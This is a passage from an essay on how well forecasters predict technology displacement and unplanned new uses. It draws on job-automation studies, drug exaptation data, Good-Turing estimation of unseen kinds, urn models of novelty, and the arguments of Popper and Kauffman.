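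Devezas, LePoire and colleagues (2008), in *Energy scenarios*, compared Marchetti's predicted shares for the end of the century with the actual ones.

| Fuel | Predicted share | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Oil | 25% | about 37% |
| Natural gas | 52% | about 25% |
| Coal | 10% | about 25% |

Shares have to add up to 100%, so the forecast's 27-point overestimate for gas is matched by underestimates of 12 points for oil and 15 for coal. From the mid-1980s the shares of most fuels had barely moved. The solar prediction already looks poor, though it has a few years left to run. By Wagenvoort's figures, solar panels produced 1.9 of the 31 petawatt-hours of electricity generated worldwide in 2024, about 6%.

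Devezas and colleagues nevertheless thought that the substitution model could be saved. They merged oil and gas into a single competitor and added energy efficiency as another, treating the fuel it saved as if it were a source of supply. With these changes, the historical pattern looked regular again. This may be a sensible way to think about energy, but it does not vindicate the original forecast, because a forecaster who can change the list of competitors afterwards can make the model fit almost any history. Modis (2024), who runs a forecasting consultancy, also refitted the model, using data since 1965. The pattern differed significantly from that of the previous hundred years, with coal and oil together losing share to gas and renewables.

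Forecasts have been more accurate over shorter periods and for simpler contests between old and new products. MacRae's doctoral thesis, *Forecasting the Decline of Superseded Technologies* (2018), tested several methods on 25 products in decline, including American steam locomotives, Japanese vinyl records and dial-up internet connections in Australia. MacRae fitted each model to data up to the point where the old product had lost about half its peak share, then forecast up to four further observations, usually a year apart. The standard S-curve was off by an average of 17% at the next observation and 39% over all four. These are percentages of a shrinking share, so they make the errors look larger than they were. Even over four observations, the better models were wrong by less than nine percentage points of market share.

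MacRae compared the S-curve with a straight line drawn through the last three observations. The straight line was more accurate at the next observation, with an average error of 12%. The two were equally accurate over two observations, and the S-curve was more accurate over longer periods. At the next observation, the S-curve was also no better than assuming that the decline would stop, although over four observations its error was less than half as large as that assumption's. Short-term displacement forecasts may therefore succeed largely because markets rarely change direction within a year or two. Fye and colleagues also found that shorter-term forecasts were more accurate for technology in general. Of the nine attributes they examined, only the forecasting method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy.

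Wagenvoort ran a much larger backtest, on 120 technologies. Forecasts made when a technology had reached 5% of its eventual level were typically within a factor of two of the truth, in some cases up to a century ahead. That is impressive over such long periods, but a factor of two is a large error for a company deciding how many factories to build. Many of the forecasts were of total use, which is harder to predict than a share. For example, Wagenvoort's forecast for solar power in 2050 has a median of about 80 petawatt-hours a year and a 90% range from 13 to 470. That median is roughly all the useful energy the world consumes today, and the forecast does not cover what people would use so much electricity for.

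Both tests leave out the failures. MacRae began with over 250 series and kept 25, all of which had clearly declined. Wagenvoort kept only technologies that had reached at least 80% of their estimated ceiling, and acknowledges a bias towards successful ones. This practice rests on an assumption that Marchetti and Nakicenovic describe and took from Fisher and Pry, that once a newcomer has a few percent of the market, it will go on to take the rest. A forecaster looking at a newcomer with 3% of a market can't be sure that it will. A fair test would include every product that once reached 3%, including those that then disappeared.

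### Evidence from firms that sell forecasts

The usual examples of successful commercial forecasting come from a single firm and seem not to have been independently audited. Technology Futures, a consultancy in Austin, Texas, advertises "an excellent track-record". In *Better Forecasts, Better Plans, Better Results* (2003), its founder, Vanston, described several of its forecasts. In 1987 the firm predicted that wireless telephones would be a major competitor to wired ones by the late 1990s. The United States had fewer than a million wireless subscribers in 1988 and more than 100 million by 2000. In 1993 the firm predicted that 1% of American households would have high-definition television by 2000, and Vanston put the figure at between 1% and 2% a few years later. These are good forecasts, but Vanston chose which ones to describe.

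Other accounts rely on the same source. The textbook *Forecasting and Management of Technology* lists fibre-optic cable replacing copper wire among the historical successes of substitution forecasting, citing Vanston. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) cites Vanston for the view that a forecast succeeds if it leads to better decisions than people would have made without it. That is a reasonable aim, but it is much harder to check than accuracy, which benefits anyone selling forecasts. Technology Futures' customers also had a stake in its forecasts. According to the firm's *Futures' Features Archive*, a group of telephone companies including AT&T and Verizon sponsored its forecasts of how soon new equipment would displace old. The same report recommended how quickly telephone companies should write off their equipment.

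The firm acknowledges that its methods have limits. Vanston and Vanston (1995), in *Planning Tools for Informed Decisions*, suggest that a technical trend can be extended with relative confidence for about half as long as it has already lasted, so ten years of data would support a five-year forecast. The rule doesn't apply to a use that nobody has taken up yet, because there is no trend to extend.

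### Jobs at risk

*The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013), the best-known forecast of job displacement, estimated how susceptible 702 American occupations were to computerisation, without using market shares. It concluded that about 47% of employment was at high risk, perhaps within a decade or two. Newspapers often reported this as a forecast that nearly half of all jobs would disappear, but Frey and Osborne had estimated what computers could do, not what employers would choose to do.

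To reach the 47% figure, Frey and Osborne started with 70 occupations that they and other experts had labelled by hand, according to Technequality, a European research project. They labelled an occupation automatable only if they were confident that machines could do all of its tasks. They then trained a statistical model to reproduce the labels from nine measures of the skills each job required, taken from a government database, and applied it to all 702 occupations. The figure is the share of jobs in occupations that the model gave at least a 70% chance of being automatable.

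The experts' judgement was therefore the only evidence that any job was automatable. The model could extend their opinions to similar jobs but could not check them, and its results sometimes differed from theirs. According to American Action Forum's *Understanding Job Loss Predictions From Artificial Intelligence*, the experts had marked restaurant servers as safe, yet the model gave them a 94% chance of automation. It gave surveyors, whom the experts had marked as automatable, only a 38% chance.

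Later employment figures fit the forecast's direction better than its scale. In an opinion article, IndustryWeek compared the risk scores with changes in employment between 2013 and 2021. Occupations with higher scores were a little more likely to lose jobs, but the correlation was only 0.26, so the scores accounted for about 7% of the variation. The number of insurance underwriters, who had one of the highest scores, grew by 16.4%, while the number of recreational therapists, who had the lowest, fell by 8.9%. Cedefop, the European Union's agency for vocational training, reports a similar pattern in *Assessing the employment impact of technological change and automation*. Jobs that earlier research had classed as fully automatable were more likely than others to grow slowly or shrink over the next five years, but on average they declined by only 2%.

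These checks cover the early years of Frey and Osborne's two-decade forecast, and AI has improved greatly since 2021. The forecast runs until 2033, so it could still prove right about many occupations. But someone who used its scores to choose a career in 2013 would have benefited little so far.

### Jobs that did not exist

Even a perfect forecast of which jobs will disappear leaves out new kinds of work. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin, Salomons and Seegmiller (2024) estimated that about 60% of American workers in 2018 did kinds of work that the Census Bureau had added to its records since 1940.

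The four economists identified new work from an index of roughly 30,000 job titles, which clerks use to code the occupations that people describe in their own words on the census. The Census Bureau regularly revises the index and adds titles that have begun to appear in the answers. The economists compared successive editions and counted a title as new if the earlier edition had no equivalent, excluding mere changes of wording. Because the census does not count the workers under each title, the economists estimated employment in new work from the share of titles within each broader occupation that were new.

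This limits coverage, as defined earlier. Someone in 1940 who correctly predicted the fate of every job title then in the index would have covered only about 40% of the work Americans were doing in 2018.

But a new title does not always mean a new activity. The additions include wind turbine technicians, whose work was new, but also tattooers, whose trade is thousands of years old. Titles also tend to multiply when an occupation grows and its members specialise. The count therefore depends partly on how finely occupations are divided, and the 60% probably overstates how much work nobody could have imagined in 1940.

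The 60% is also not directly comparable with Frey and Osborne's 47%, because the two figures cover very different periods. If new titles had taken over at a constant percentage rate over the 78 years, about 21% of workers would have been in new titles after any twenty years. A forecast that left out new titles would still omit a large share of the labour market.

New work was partly predictable. The economists compared the text of patents with job descriptions to distinguish inventions that did workers' existing tasks from those that made the workers' output more useful or valuable. New job titles appeared mainly in occupations exposed to the second kind. A forecaster might therefore be able to predict roughly where new work will appear, but not what it will be.

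### Radiologists, call centres and young workers

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that AI would be better at the job within five years, or perhaps ten. The task, the people who did it and the number of scans they read were all known, so this should have been easy to forecast. Yet Lohr (2025) reported in the New York Times, in *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon*, that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant to refer to image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

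Radiologists also advise other doctors, carry out procedures and take responsibility for the diagnosis, so software can take over part of the job without removing the need for the person. The amount of work can also change. If software did 30% of the work on each scan but hospitals ordered 50% more scans, radiologists would have 5% more scan work to do. A forecaster who knew exactly what share of the work machines would take over could still get the number of jobs wrong, because that number also depends on demand. The Fisher-Pry model has the same limitation, since it is used to forecast a new technology's share of a market but not the market's total size.

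In call centres, displacement may now have begun. Revelio Labs (2026), in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, found that employment was 5.3% below its peak of December 2023. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots, though the timing alone doesn't prove that chatbots caused it. It has also not reached everywhere. In the Philippines, a centre of the industry, contact centres and similar firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, as The Straits Times (2026) reported in *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?*

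The evidence on young workers is also mixed. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that US employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. *Generative AI* (Banque de France, 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, but total employment has not noticeably dropped. A Canadian government study, described in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, 2026), found that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

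If AI is behind the American gap, Frey and Osborne's method could not have predicted this kind of displacement. They scored whole occupations, so junior and senior accountants got the same risk score. The new figures suggest that employers may keep experienced staff and stop hiring beginners, which matters a great deal to a student choosing a course but hardly shows in the total for an occupation.

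Statistics of this kind also make displacement easier to see than new work. Governments already count call centre workers, so a 5% fall is visible within a few years. Someone whose job exists only because of AI may be counted under an old occupational code for years before the census adds a title for that job. Until then, a displacement forecast can look more complete than it is because the new jobs are not counted separately.

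### More accurate, or only easier to score?

Displacement forecasts are easier to state and score. People already track market share, so a forecaster can write a precise question about it in advance, which is rarely possible for a new use. But the forecaster still has to make a specific prediction. Frey and Osborne predicted what was possible and gave no firm date, so people can still argue about whether they were wrong.

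It is much less clear that displacement forecasts are more accurate than forecasts of new uses. No study appears to have scored both over the same periods and by the same rules. Wise's finding that Americans predicted machines better than their effects does not settle the question, because job loss is one of those effects.

The successful displacement forecasts also had the advantage of being made after the change had begun. MacRae's products were halfway through their decline before the forecasts began, and Wagenvoort's technologies had already reached 5% of their eventual level. Forecasts of new uses can do well under similar conditions, as Myer and Dodds's did for network mail, which people were already using. When Hinton spoke in 2016, by contrast, almost no hospital had software reading scans without a radiologist, so there was hardly any market share to extrapolate. A forecast's accuracy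 may therefore depend more on whether people have already begun to change what they do than on whether the forecast concerns a replacement or a new use.

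## How often do unplanned uses appear, and can their number be estimated?

Researchers can count the unplanned uses of medicines because medicine is one of the few industries that record both what a product was for when it went on sale and what people did with it later. In the United States, a company can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it for a named condition, so its original use is on record. Doctors may then prescribe it for any other condition they think it will help, although the company may not advertise these "off-label" uses. Commercial databases list new uses as evidence for them appears, and every disease has a standard code.

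Many of the later uses are exaptations, in which people use an existing thing for a function that its makers did not design it for. The biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba introduced the term in 1982 for traits such as feathers, which kept animals warm and dry before helping them fly. The tuberculosis drug Marsilid, for example, became the first antidepressant after it lifted patients' mood. Somebody other than the designer may have foreseen the new use, so an exaptation is not always an omission.

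### Later uses of 83 medicines

Andriani, Ali and Mastrogiorgio (2017), in *Measuring exaptation and its impact on innovation, search and problem-solving*, counted the uses of 83 drugs with new active ingredients that the FDA approved from 1998 to 2000. The drugs had 151 uses when they entered the market and had gained another 430, about five per drug, by 2013. Of these new uses, 179 (42%) were exaptations, though another table in the paper gives 182.

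The 83 drugs ended up with 581 uses. A forecaster who listed only the entry uses would have covered roughly 26% of them. One who also foresaw every later use except the exaptations would have covered roughly 69%.

That second forecaster would still have missed nearly all of the most important later uses. Andriani and colleagues called a use radical if it provided a new or greatly improved treatment for a disease that doctors had treated poorly or not at all. Only about 20 of the later uses (4.6%) met this standard, and about 95% of those were exaptations. Only about one in ten exaptations was radical.

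Entry uses look more important when one counts prescriptions instead of uses. Andriani and colleagues cite an estimate that about 21% of American prescriptions are off-label, rising to 46% in some fields, such as heart medicines. So most prescriptions are for approved purposes, even though most of the entries in the catalogue are for something else. (The two categories don't match exactly, because the FDA sometimes approves a later use.)

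The exaptations were also very unevenly distributed. The average was 2.2 per drug, but 46 of the 83 drugs had none and one had 45. The most likely number of unplanned uses for a new drug is therefore zero. The researchers could not rule out that the numbers follow a power law, a distribution in which a few enormous values are normal. In such a distribution, one more extreme case can change the average a great deal.

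### Which later uses were unplanned?

To decide whether a later use was an exaptation, Andriani and colleagues first measured its distance from the entry use. They used the International Classification of Diseases, which divides diseases into 17 main classes and each class into smaller groups. The distance was large if the two uses fell in different main classes, intermediate if they shared a main class but not a group, and short if they shared both. Tolcapone, for example, entered the market as a treatment for Parkinson's disease, a disease of the nervous system. Doctors later used it for depression, a mental disorder, so the distance was large. When a use matched several codes, the researchers took the shortest distance, which made them less likely to find an exaptation.

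They then looked for evidence that people had known about a use before the drug went on sale. In 26 cases they found an earlier publication linking the drug to the disease, so they did not count these as exaptations. They also checked whether the company's patents already pointed to the use, but this made little difference to the results.

The classification is sometimes misleading. A drug for cancer pain, for example, might be listed under tumours and look like a treatment for cancer. Two people therefore also judged every case by reading about the disease and how the drug acts on the body. If they disagreed, they did more research until they agreed. They accepted 162 of the 224 exaptations that the distance measure had found and added 20 others.

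The published 42% comes from these case-by-case judgements. The distance measure alone would have given 52%, and counting only the uses on which both methods agreed would have given 38%. The broad finding holds under all three methods, but because of the same problem of grain, another pair of judges could easily have reached a figure several points higher or lower.

The search for earlier knowledge could also miss a use that a company scientist had thought of but never published or patented, and the study would then wrongly count it as unplanned. The database misses uses that doctors never reported, so the total number of later uses is probably too low. Andriani and colleagues also make the stronger claim that nobody could list all of a product's functions in advance, but a count of the uses that did appear can't establish that.

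### Thalidomide

The most extreme case in the sample was thalidomide, which a West German company began selling as a sedative in 1957. According to *Renaissance of Phoenix Drug Thalidomide*, doctors in many countries also prescribed it for morning sickness. Manufacturers withdrew it in 1961 after it caused severe malformations in babies whose mothers had taken it.

In 1964 a doctor named Jacob Sheskin gave thalidomide to a patient with a very painful complication of leprosy. He was using the drug for its original purpose, sedation, but the complication itself cleared up, so he discovered a new use by accident.

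Scientists found some of the later uses more deliberately. *Molecular Mechanisms of the Teratogenic Effects of Thalidomide* reports that researchers showed in 1994 that thalidomide stops new blood vessels from growing, which suggested that it might work against cancer. In 1999 others showed that it was effective against multiple myeloma, a cancer of the blood. A cancer researcher in 1995 might well have foreseen this use, though nobody selling the drug as a sedative in 1957 could have been expected to.

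Thalidomide alone accounts for 45 exaptations, a quarter of the total, and seven of the roughly 20 radical uses. Without it, the average falls from 2.2 exaptations per drug to 1.6, and the share of later uses that were exaptations falls from 42% to about 35%.

Thalidomide also had more than fifty years to acquire new uses, while most of the other drugs had about fifteen. When other countries had approved a drug before the FDA did, Andriani and colleagues counted new uses from the earlier approval. For thalidomide, that was its approval as a sedative, so even the leprosy treatment, for which the FDA approved it in 1998, counts as a later use.

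### Predicting how many and predicting which

The number of later uses was fairly steady from year to year. Drugs approved in 1998 gained an average of 6.1 each, those from 1999 gained 5.1 and those from 2000 gained 4.2. Someone who knew the first two averages could have reasonably guessed the third without knowing what any of the drugs did. In a follow-up, *Functional diversification and exaptation*, Andriani and Cattani (2022) also found regularities in how many new uses drugs acquire and how far these are from the original use.

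Most of the new uses also appeared early. Andriani and colleagues cite a study by DeMonaco, Ali and von Hippel (2006), which found 143 new uses for the 29 new drugs approved in 1998 within about five years. By 2013 the same drugs had 176 new uses, so roughly four-fifths had appeared in the first third of the period.

DeMonaco and colleagues also identified the first article to report each new use and surveyed its authors to learn who had made the discovery. Practising clinicians had discovered 82 of the 143 uses, or 57%, independently of research at drug companies or universities. A forecaster who consulted only the companies' own scientists would therefore have missed the clinicians who went on to discover more than half of the new uses.

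Naming the uses in advance is much harder. Some researchers have tried with software that looks for patterns in existing knowledge about drugs, genes and diseases. Mayers, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Time-resolved evaluation of compound repositioning predictions on a text-mined knowledge network*, hid some of the known uses from such a program and tested whether it could recover them. The program ranked a real use above a randomly chosen wrong one 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

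A score of 0.95 isn't high enough for the program to replace the clinicians. If a drug has one undiscovered use among 2,000 diseases, a program with that score would on average rank about 100 wrong diseases above the right one, and somebody would have to test them all. The test was also easier than real forecasting, because the program could draw on knowledge that scientists had gained after discovering the hidden uses. Mayers and colleagues noted that this kind of screening had found new uses for few drugs, and built a stricter test that gave the program only what people knew at a given date.

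An estimate of how many unplanned uses will appear is useful even if it doesn't identify them. For example, a hospital regulator who expects a hundred new off-label uses next year can hire people to monitor them, but can't warn doctors about any particular one.

The medical figures can't be applied directly to other technologies, because a drug travels through the whole body and can affect many organs, and doctors who find a new use have reasons to publish it. He, Lee and Lee (2024), in *Innovation beyond intention*, looked for exaptation in 3.4 million American patents granted between 1980 and 2010. They gave a patent a high score if it closely resembled an earlier patent it cited but applied to a different field. The average of each patent's highest score rose by 28% to 39%, depending on the type of technology. But the score measures borrowing between fields, much of which inventors planned,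 so it can't show whether 42% is typical. Some of the rise could also be an artefact, since a patent that cites more predecessors has more chances of a high score.

### The Good-Turing estimate

Statisticians have a way to estimate how often something unfamiliar will turn up, even when they can't say what it will be. It comes from a problem in ecology. A naturalist who has caught a few hundred insects wants to know the chance that the next one will belong to a species not yet in the collection. In *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, Good (1953) gave an answer that the mathematician Alan Turing had suggested to him:

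$$\Pr(\text{the next observation is of an unseen kind}) \approx \frac{n_1}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of observations and $n_1$ is the number of kinds seen exactly once.

Shuffling the $N$ observations and looking at the last one shows why this works. Its kind is new only if none of the other observations share it, which means that the kind occurs exactly once in the sample. There are $n_1$ such observations, so the chance that the last one is of a new kind is $n_1/N$.

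The algebra gives the same answer. Let $p_i$ be the probability that an observation is of kind $i$. The chance that the last observation is of a kind absent from the first $N-1$ is

$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{N-1}$$

The expected number of kinds seen exactly once in all $N$ observations is

$$\sum_i N p_i(1-p_i)^{N-1}$$

The second sum is $N$ times the first, so dividing the number of kinds seen once by $N$ estimates the chance of a surprise. Strictly, this estimates the chance that the last observation was a surprise, not that the next one will be, but the difference is negligible in a large sample.

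Suppose an organisation has recorded 200 incidents in which people misused a system, and 18 kinds of misuse occurred only once. The estimate is then that about 9% (18/200) of the next few incidents will be of a kind not yet in the record.

The 9% is the share of incidents that belong to missing kinds of misuse, not the share of kinds that are missing. It could consist of 20 kinds that each make up 0.45% of incidents, or of 9,000 kinds that each make up 0.001%. The estimate also doesn't measure severity, so the missing kinds could be trivial or catastrophic.

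A related formula predicts how many new kinds will appear as the record grows. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) describes it as the Good-Toulmin estimate. If the record grows by a fraction $t$ of its present size, the expected number of new kinds is approximately

$$t\,n_1 - t^2 n_2 + t^3 n_3 - t^4 n_4 + \dots$$

where $n_2$ is the number of kinds seen twice, and so on. Suppose the organisation also has 10 kinds seen twice, 6 seen three times and 4 seen four times. For another 100 incidents, $t$ is 0.5, and the first four terms give 9 − 2.5 + 0.75 − 0.25, or about 7 new kinds. The formula becomes unreliable once the record more than doubles, because the powers of $t$ then grow instead of shrinking.

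Both formulas need a record of how often each kind of use occurred. The drug database that Andriani and colleagues used lists each use only once, however many patients received the drug for it. It therefore can't supply these counts, but prescription records might.

### What the estimate takes for granted

Good assumed a random sample from a population that stays the same, but incident records are rarely random samples. Journalists report unusual cases more readily than familiar ones, which would make $n_1$ too large. Victims may not recognise a new kind of fraud as fraud, which would make $n_1$ too small. Incidents also influence one another. If a newspaper describes a trick and fifty people copy it, the record gains fifty entries but very little new information about how varied misuse is.

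The estimate also depends on how the organisation sorts its incidents. If an analyst decides that 9 of the 18 unique kinds are variants of familiar ones, the estimate drops from 9% to 4.5%, even though the incidents are the same.

*Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) reports a proof that, even with a perfect random sample, no estimator can be relied on to get the proportional size of the unseen part of a population right without some assumption about how common the different kinds are. For example, if every kind in a record has occurred at least twice, the Good-Turing estimate is zero, though some kinds may still be missing.

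AI researchers have started to use the estimate to decide when they have tested a system enough. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, developed a version for developers who check results as they come in. Ordinary statistical limits are unreliable in that situation, because someone who checks repeatedly and stops at the first reassuring figure will sometimes stop on a fluke. The new method gives an upper limit that holds, with a chosen level of confidence, at every check. The researchers tried it on records of programmers working with AI coding agents.

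Li and colleagues also offer a practical answer to the sorting problem. A developer can count a failure as new if existing fixes would not have dealt with it. This resembles the first section's test for forecasts, which is whether somebody would have acted differently. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the Good-Turing idea by also counting situations that a machine-learning system has encountered too rarely to handle reliably.

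Li and colleagues assume that tasks come from a fixed distribution, meaning that the mix of things people ask the system to do never changes. Under this assumption, the chance of an unseen failure can only fall as testing continues. They can adjust for a difference between the tasks in testing and those after release, but only if the developer knows the difference.

This assumption fails when the technology changes. Suppose all 200 incidents in the example involved a chatbot that could only write text, and the company then lets it send email and make payments. People can now misuse it in new ways. The 9% estimate applies to the old chatbot, and the true chance of a new kind of incident may now be 30%. The organisation could start a fresh record after every major release, but it would then have few incidents to work with when it most needed an estimate.

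### When one new use makes others possible

People were looking for ways to allow for unknown possibilities long before Good. In *Predicting the Unpredictable*, Zabell (1992) traces one of them to the English mathematician Augustus De Morgan, who in 1838 added a catch-all category for kinds not yet seen. If an observer knew of $t$ kinds at the start and has made $N$ observations, De Morgan's rule gives the catch-all a probability of

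$$\frac{1}{N+t+1}$$

With 40 known kinds and 200 incidents, that is about 0.4%. The rule does not account for how often new kinds have been turning up, so the result would be the same if half of the incidents had been surprises. Zabell describes a more flexible version that gives the catch-all a larger or smaller weight, but the catch-all's probability still falls steadily as observations accumulate.

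Zabell shows that drawing balls from an urn can produce De Morgan's probabilities. Each known kind has a coloured ball, and one black ball stands for everything unknown. After each draw, one returns the ball and adds another, which has the same colour if the drawn ball was coloured and a new colour if it was black. There is always one black ball, so finding something new does not make further discoveries more likely.

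One new use of a technology often makes others possible. When home internet connections were slow, hardly anyone could share videos online. Once connections became fast, people could also use video to teach, advertise and defraud one another. The biologist Stuart Kauffman calls the things that are one step away from what already exists the "adjacent possible". Tria, Loreto and colleagues (2013) built this idea into a mathematical model of drawing balls from an urn in *The dynamics of correlated novelties*.

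In the urn model, one draws a ball at random, records its colour and returns it with $\rho$ extra balls of the same colour, which makes familiar colours more likely to recur. If the colour has never been drawn before, one also adds $\nu+1$ balls, each of a colour new to the urn.

Suppose the urn starts with one red and one blue ball, $\rho$ is 2 and $\nu$ is 1. If the first draw is red, which is a new colour, we return the ball and add two more reds, a green and a yellow. The urn now holds six balls, three of them in undrawn colours. If the next draw is green, we return it and add two more greens, a white and a black. The number of undrawn colours rises to four, even though green is no longer one of them. White and black could not have been drawn earlier, because they enter the urn only after green is drawn.

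If $\nu$ is smaller than $\rho$, new colours become rarer but never stop appearing. In the long run, the number of different colours drawn grows roughly as $N^{\nu/\rho}$. In the example the exponent is 1/2, so a hundred times as many draws produce about ten times as many colours. If $\nu$ is larger than $\rho$, new colours eventually appear at a constant rate.

Tria and colleagues compared the model with data on the words in a collection of texts, the songs people played on a music website, the Wikipedia pages people edited, and the tags people attached to web bookmarks and other items. In all four, the number of different items grew more slowly than the record, as the urn model predicts when $\nu$ is smaller than $\rho$. *Dynamics on expanding spaces*, a review by the same researchers (Loreto, Servedio and colleagues, 2017), gives growth exponents of 0.45 for words and 0.78 for bookmark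 tags. A text ten times as long would therefore contain about 2.8 times as many different words, while ten times as much tagging would produce about six times as many different tags. An older model by the economist Herbert Simon assumed that new items arrive at a constant rate, which doesn't fit these data.

Related items also appeared in clusters in the data. People who played a song by one writer tended to play others by the same writer soon afterwards, and the clusters largely disappeared when the researchers shuffled the order of events. The basic urn can't reproduce this clustering, but Tria and colleagues made a version that did, in which drawing a ball temporarily makes related balls more likely to be drawn.

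This is good evidence that new experiences lead to further new experiences, but only indirect evidence about new uses of technology. Many of the "novelties" in the data were new only to one person, such as the first time a listener played a song that millions already knew. Tria and colleagues could see what people did but not the possibilities each step had opened up. They described their results as consistent with Kauffman's idea and suggested that the model might apply to innovation, but they did not test it on inventions.

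The Good-Turing estimate can still be useful under the urn model. When new colours arrive quickly, many will have come up only once, so $n_1/N$ will also be high and can roughly match the probability that the next draw is a new colour. Both the estimate and the urn model fail when somebody changes the urn from outside, as the company did by letting its chatbot make payments. A forecaster also has to estimate $\nu$ and $\rho$ from an existing record, so the urn model can't predict how many uses people will find for a technology that nobody has used yet.

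## Why do unlisted uses escape forecasters?

Forecasters can sometimes estimate how many new uses will appear, but they can rarely name them. Some thinkers believe this is unavoidable because nobody can foresee certain kinds of novelty. Psychologists have found a more ordinary cause. People who see a list of possibilities underestimate the chance that something not on it will happen. Forecasting tournaments do little to correct this because they score only forecasts on questions that somebody thought to ask.

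### Popper on future knowledge

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history. His targets were theories, such as Marxism, that claim to have found laws of historical development. His argument, as naimisha_forest sets it out in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, has two premises: the growth of human knowledge strongly influences history, and no rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.

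Popper found the second premise convincing in itself: "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". If someone in 1957 had known exactly how the internet would work, that knowledge would already have existed in 1957. He accepted that this was not a proof, but said he had proved elsewhere that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

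The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the point in *After Virtue* (1981) with a story about the wheel. Someone in the Old Stone Age predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. A friend asks what a wheel is. The forecaster describes the rim, spokes and hub, then realises that describing the wheel has meant inventing it, so nobody can invent it in the next ten years.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the premise is true only because of how Popper defined future knowledge. If it means "what people will know later and don't know now", then nobody knows it now. But people could still predict much of what others will later accept as knowledge, and each successful prediction would stop counting as future knowledge. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells a class that they can't know the answers to the questions they don't know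 the answers to, which is true but doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions.

Another reply, which matters more for forecasts of use, is that people can often foresee something in outline without knowing how to make it. Mises Wire mentions that some people predicted television at the start of the twentieth century without knowing how to build a set. MacIntyre's forecaster could likewise have predicted that people would find an easier way to move heavy loads than dragging them. Neighbours who believed this could have started clearing wider paths, so the forecast would have passed the first section's test of whether somebody could have acted on it.

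Many new uses need no new knowledge. In 1880 people already had telephones and knew all they needed to make sociable calls, so Popper's argument can't explain why the telephone companies failed to expect such calls. The argument fits thalidomide's use against cancer better, because that use depended on later research.

The microwave oven lies between these cases. Andriani and colleagues recount that in 1945 an engineer named Spencer noticed that a magnetron, a component of radar equipment, had melted a candy bar in his pocket. His employer, Raytheon, introduced the first microwave oven two years later. Someone had to discover that a magnetron could cook, but anyone with a magnetron and some food could have discovered it.

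Popper wrote that his argument rules out predicting history only to the extent that new knowledge may influence it, and that economists, for example, can still predict what will happen under given conditions. The argument therefore applies to uses that depend on a later discovery, and much less to new uses of things people already have and understand.

### Kauffman on the uses of a screwdriver

Stuart Kauffman's argument also applies to existing objects. *The Third Transition in Science* (Kauffman and Roli, 2021) is mainly about evolution, but it illustrates the point with a screwdriver. A person can use a screwdriver to drive a screw, open a can of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. They can also tie it to a stick to spear fish, or rent the spear to local fishermen for 5% of the catch.

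They give two reasons why nobody can list all the uses of an object. First, its uses depend on its surroundings and on what its users want and can do, and nobody can foresee all of these. In 1690, for instance, nobody could have used a screwdriver to short an electrical connection. Second, nobody can deduce the missing uses from the known ones. For example, someone can't deduce that an engine block's sharp corners will crack coconuts from the fact that the block makes a good paperweight.

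New uses can also make further uses possible. Kauffman and Roli describe how the swim bladder, which keeps a fish level in the water, probably evolved from the lungs of earlier fish. Once it existed, a worm or bacterium could evolve to live inside it, though natural selection had not shaped the bladder for that purpose.

Kauffman and Roli are probably right that nobody can write a complete list of an object's uses. But forecasters need only the uses that will matter to the people they advise, and a list can include most of these and still be far from complete. Kauffman and Roli themselves thought of eight uses for a screwdriver, and a locksmith or a burglar could add more.

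The point about deduction is also weaker than it looks. Knowing that an engine block works as a paperweight doesn't help us much in guessing that it can crack coconuts, but knowing that it is heavy, hard and sharp-cornered suggests both uses. Kauffman and Roli reply that nobody can logically prove a new use from a thing's known properties. This is true, but forecasters rarely claim that kind of certainty, and an informed guess that turned out right four times in ten would be very useful.

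Kauffman and Roli also reject guesses of this kind. They argue that one can't assign probabilities without knowing every possible outcome, so "we truly have no well-founded expectations" about new adaptations. But a forecaster can complete the set of outcomes by adding a catch-all category. Someone who can't read three faces of a fair six-sided die can still assign a 50% chance to rolling one of them. The catch-all's probability is much harder to estimate for new uses, but the Good-Turing method can estimate it when the record is good enough and conditions are stable.

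Kauffman and Roli's own model also predicts how many new things will appear without saying what they will be. If $M_t$ things exist at time $t$, the number at the next step is

$$M_{t+1} = M_t + \sum_{i=1}^{M_t} \alpha_i \binom{M_t}{i}$$

The last term counts the ways of choosing $i$ of the existing things, and $\alpha_i$ is the chance that such a combination produces something new, which falls as $i$ increases. Going from ten things to twenty raises the number of possible pairs from 45 to 190 and the number of triples from 120 to 1,140. The number of things therefore grows very slowly at first and then very quickly.

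The model predicts that a few inventions will have many descendants and most will have few, following a power law with a slope between −1.1 and −1.35. Kauffman and Roli report a slope of −1.30 for citations among three million American patents. The match is encouraging, but a power law doesn't show which inventions will have descendants or what people will use them for.

An essay published by WEKU (2011), an American radio station, applies Kauffman's idea to new businesses. It claims that nobody alive when the computer was invented could have foreseen the Web. But Will Jenkins came close in his 1946 story about connected home computers. A newspaper publisher who took the story seriously could have prepared for some of what followed, even though Jenkins did not describe web pages or browsers.

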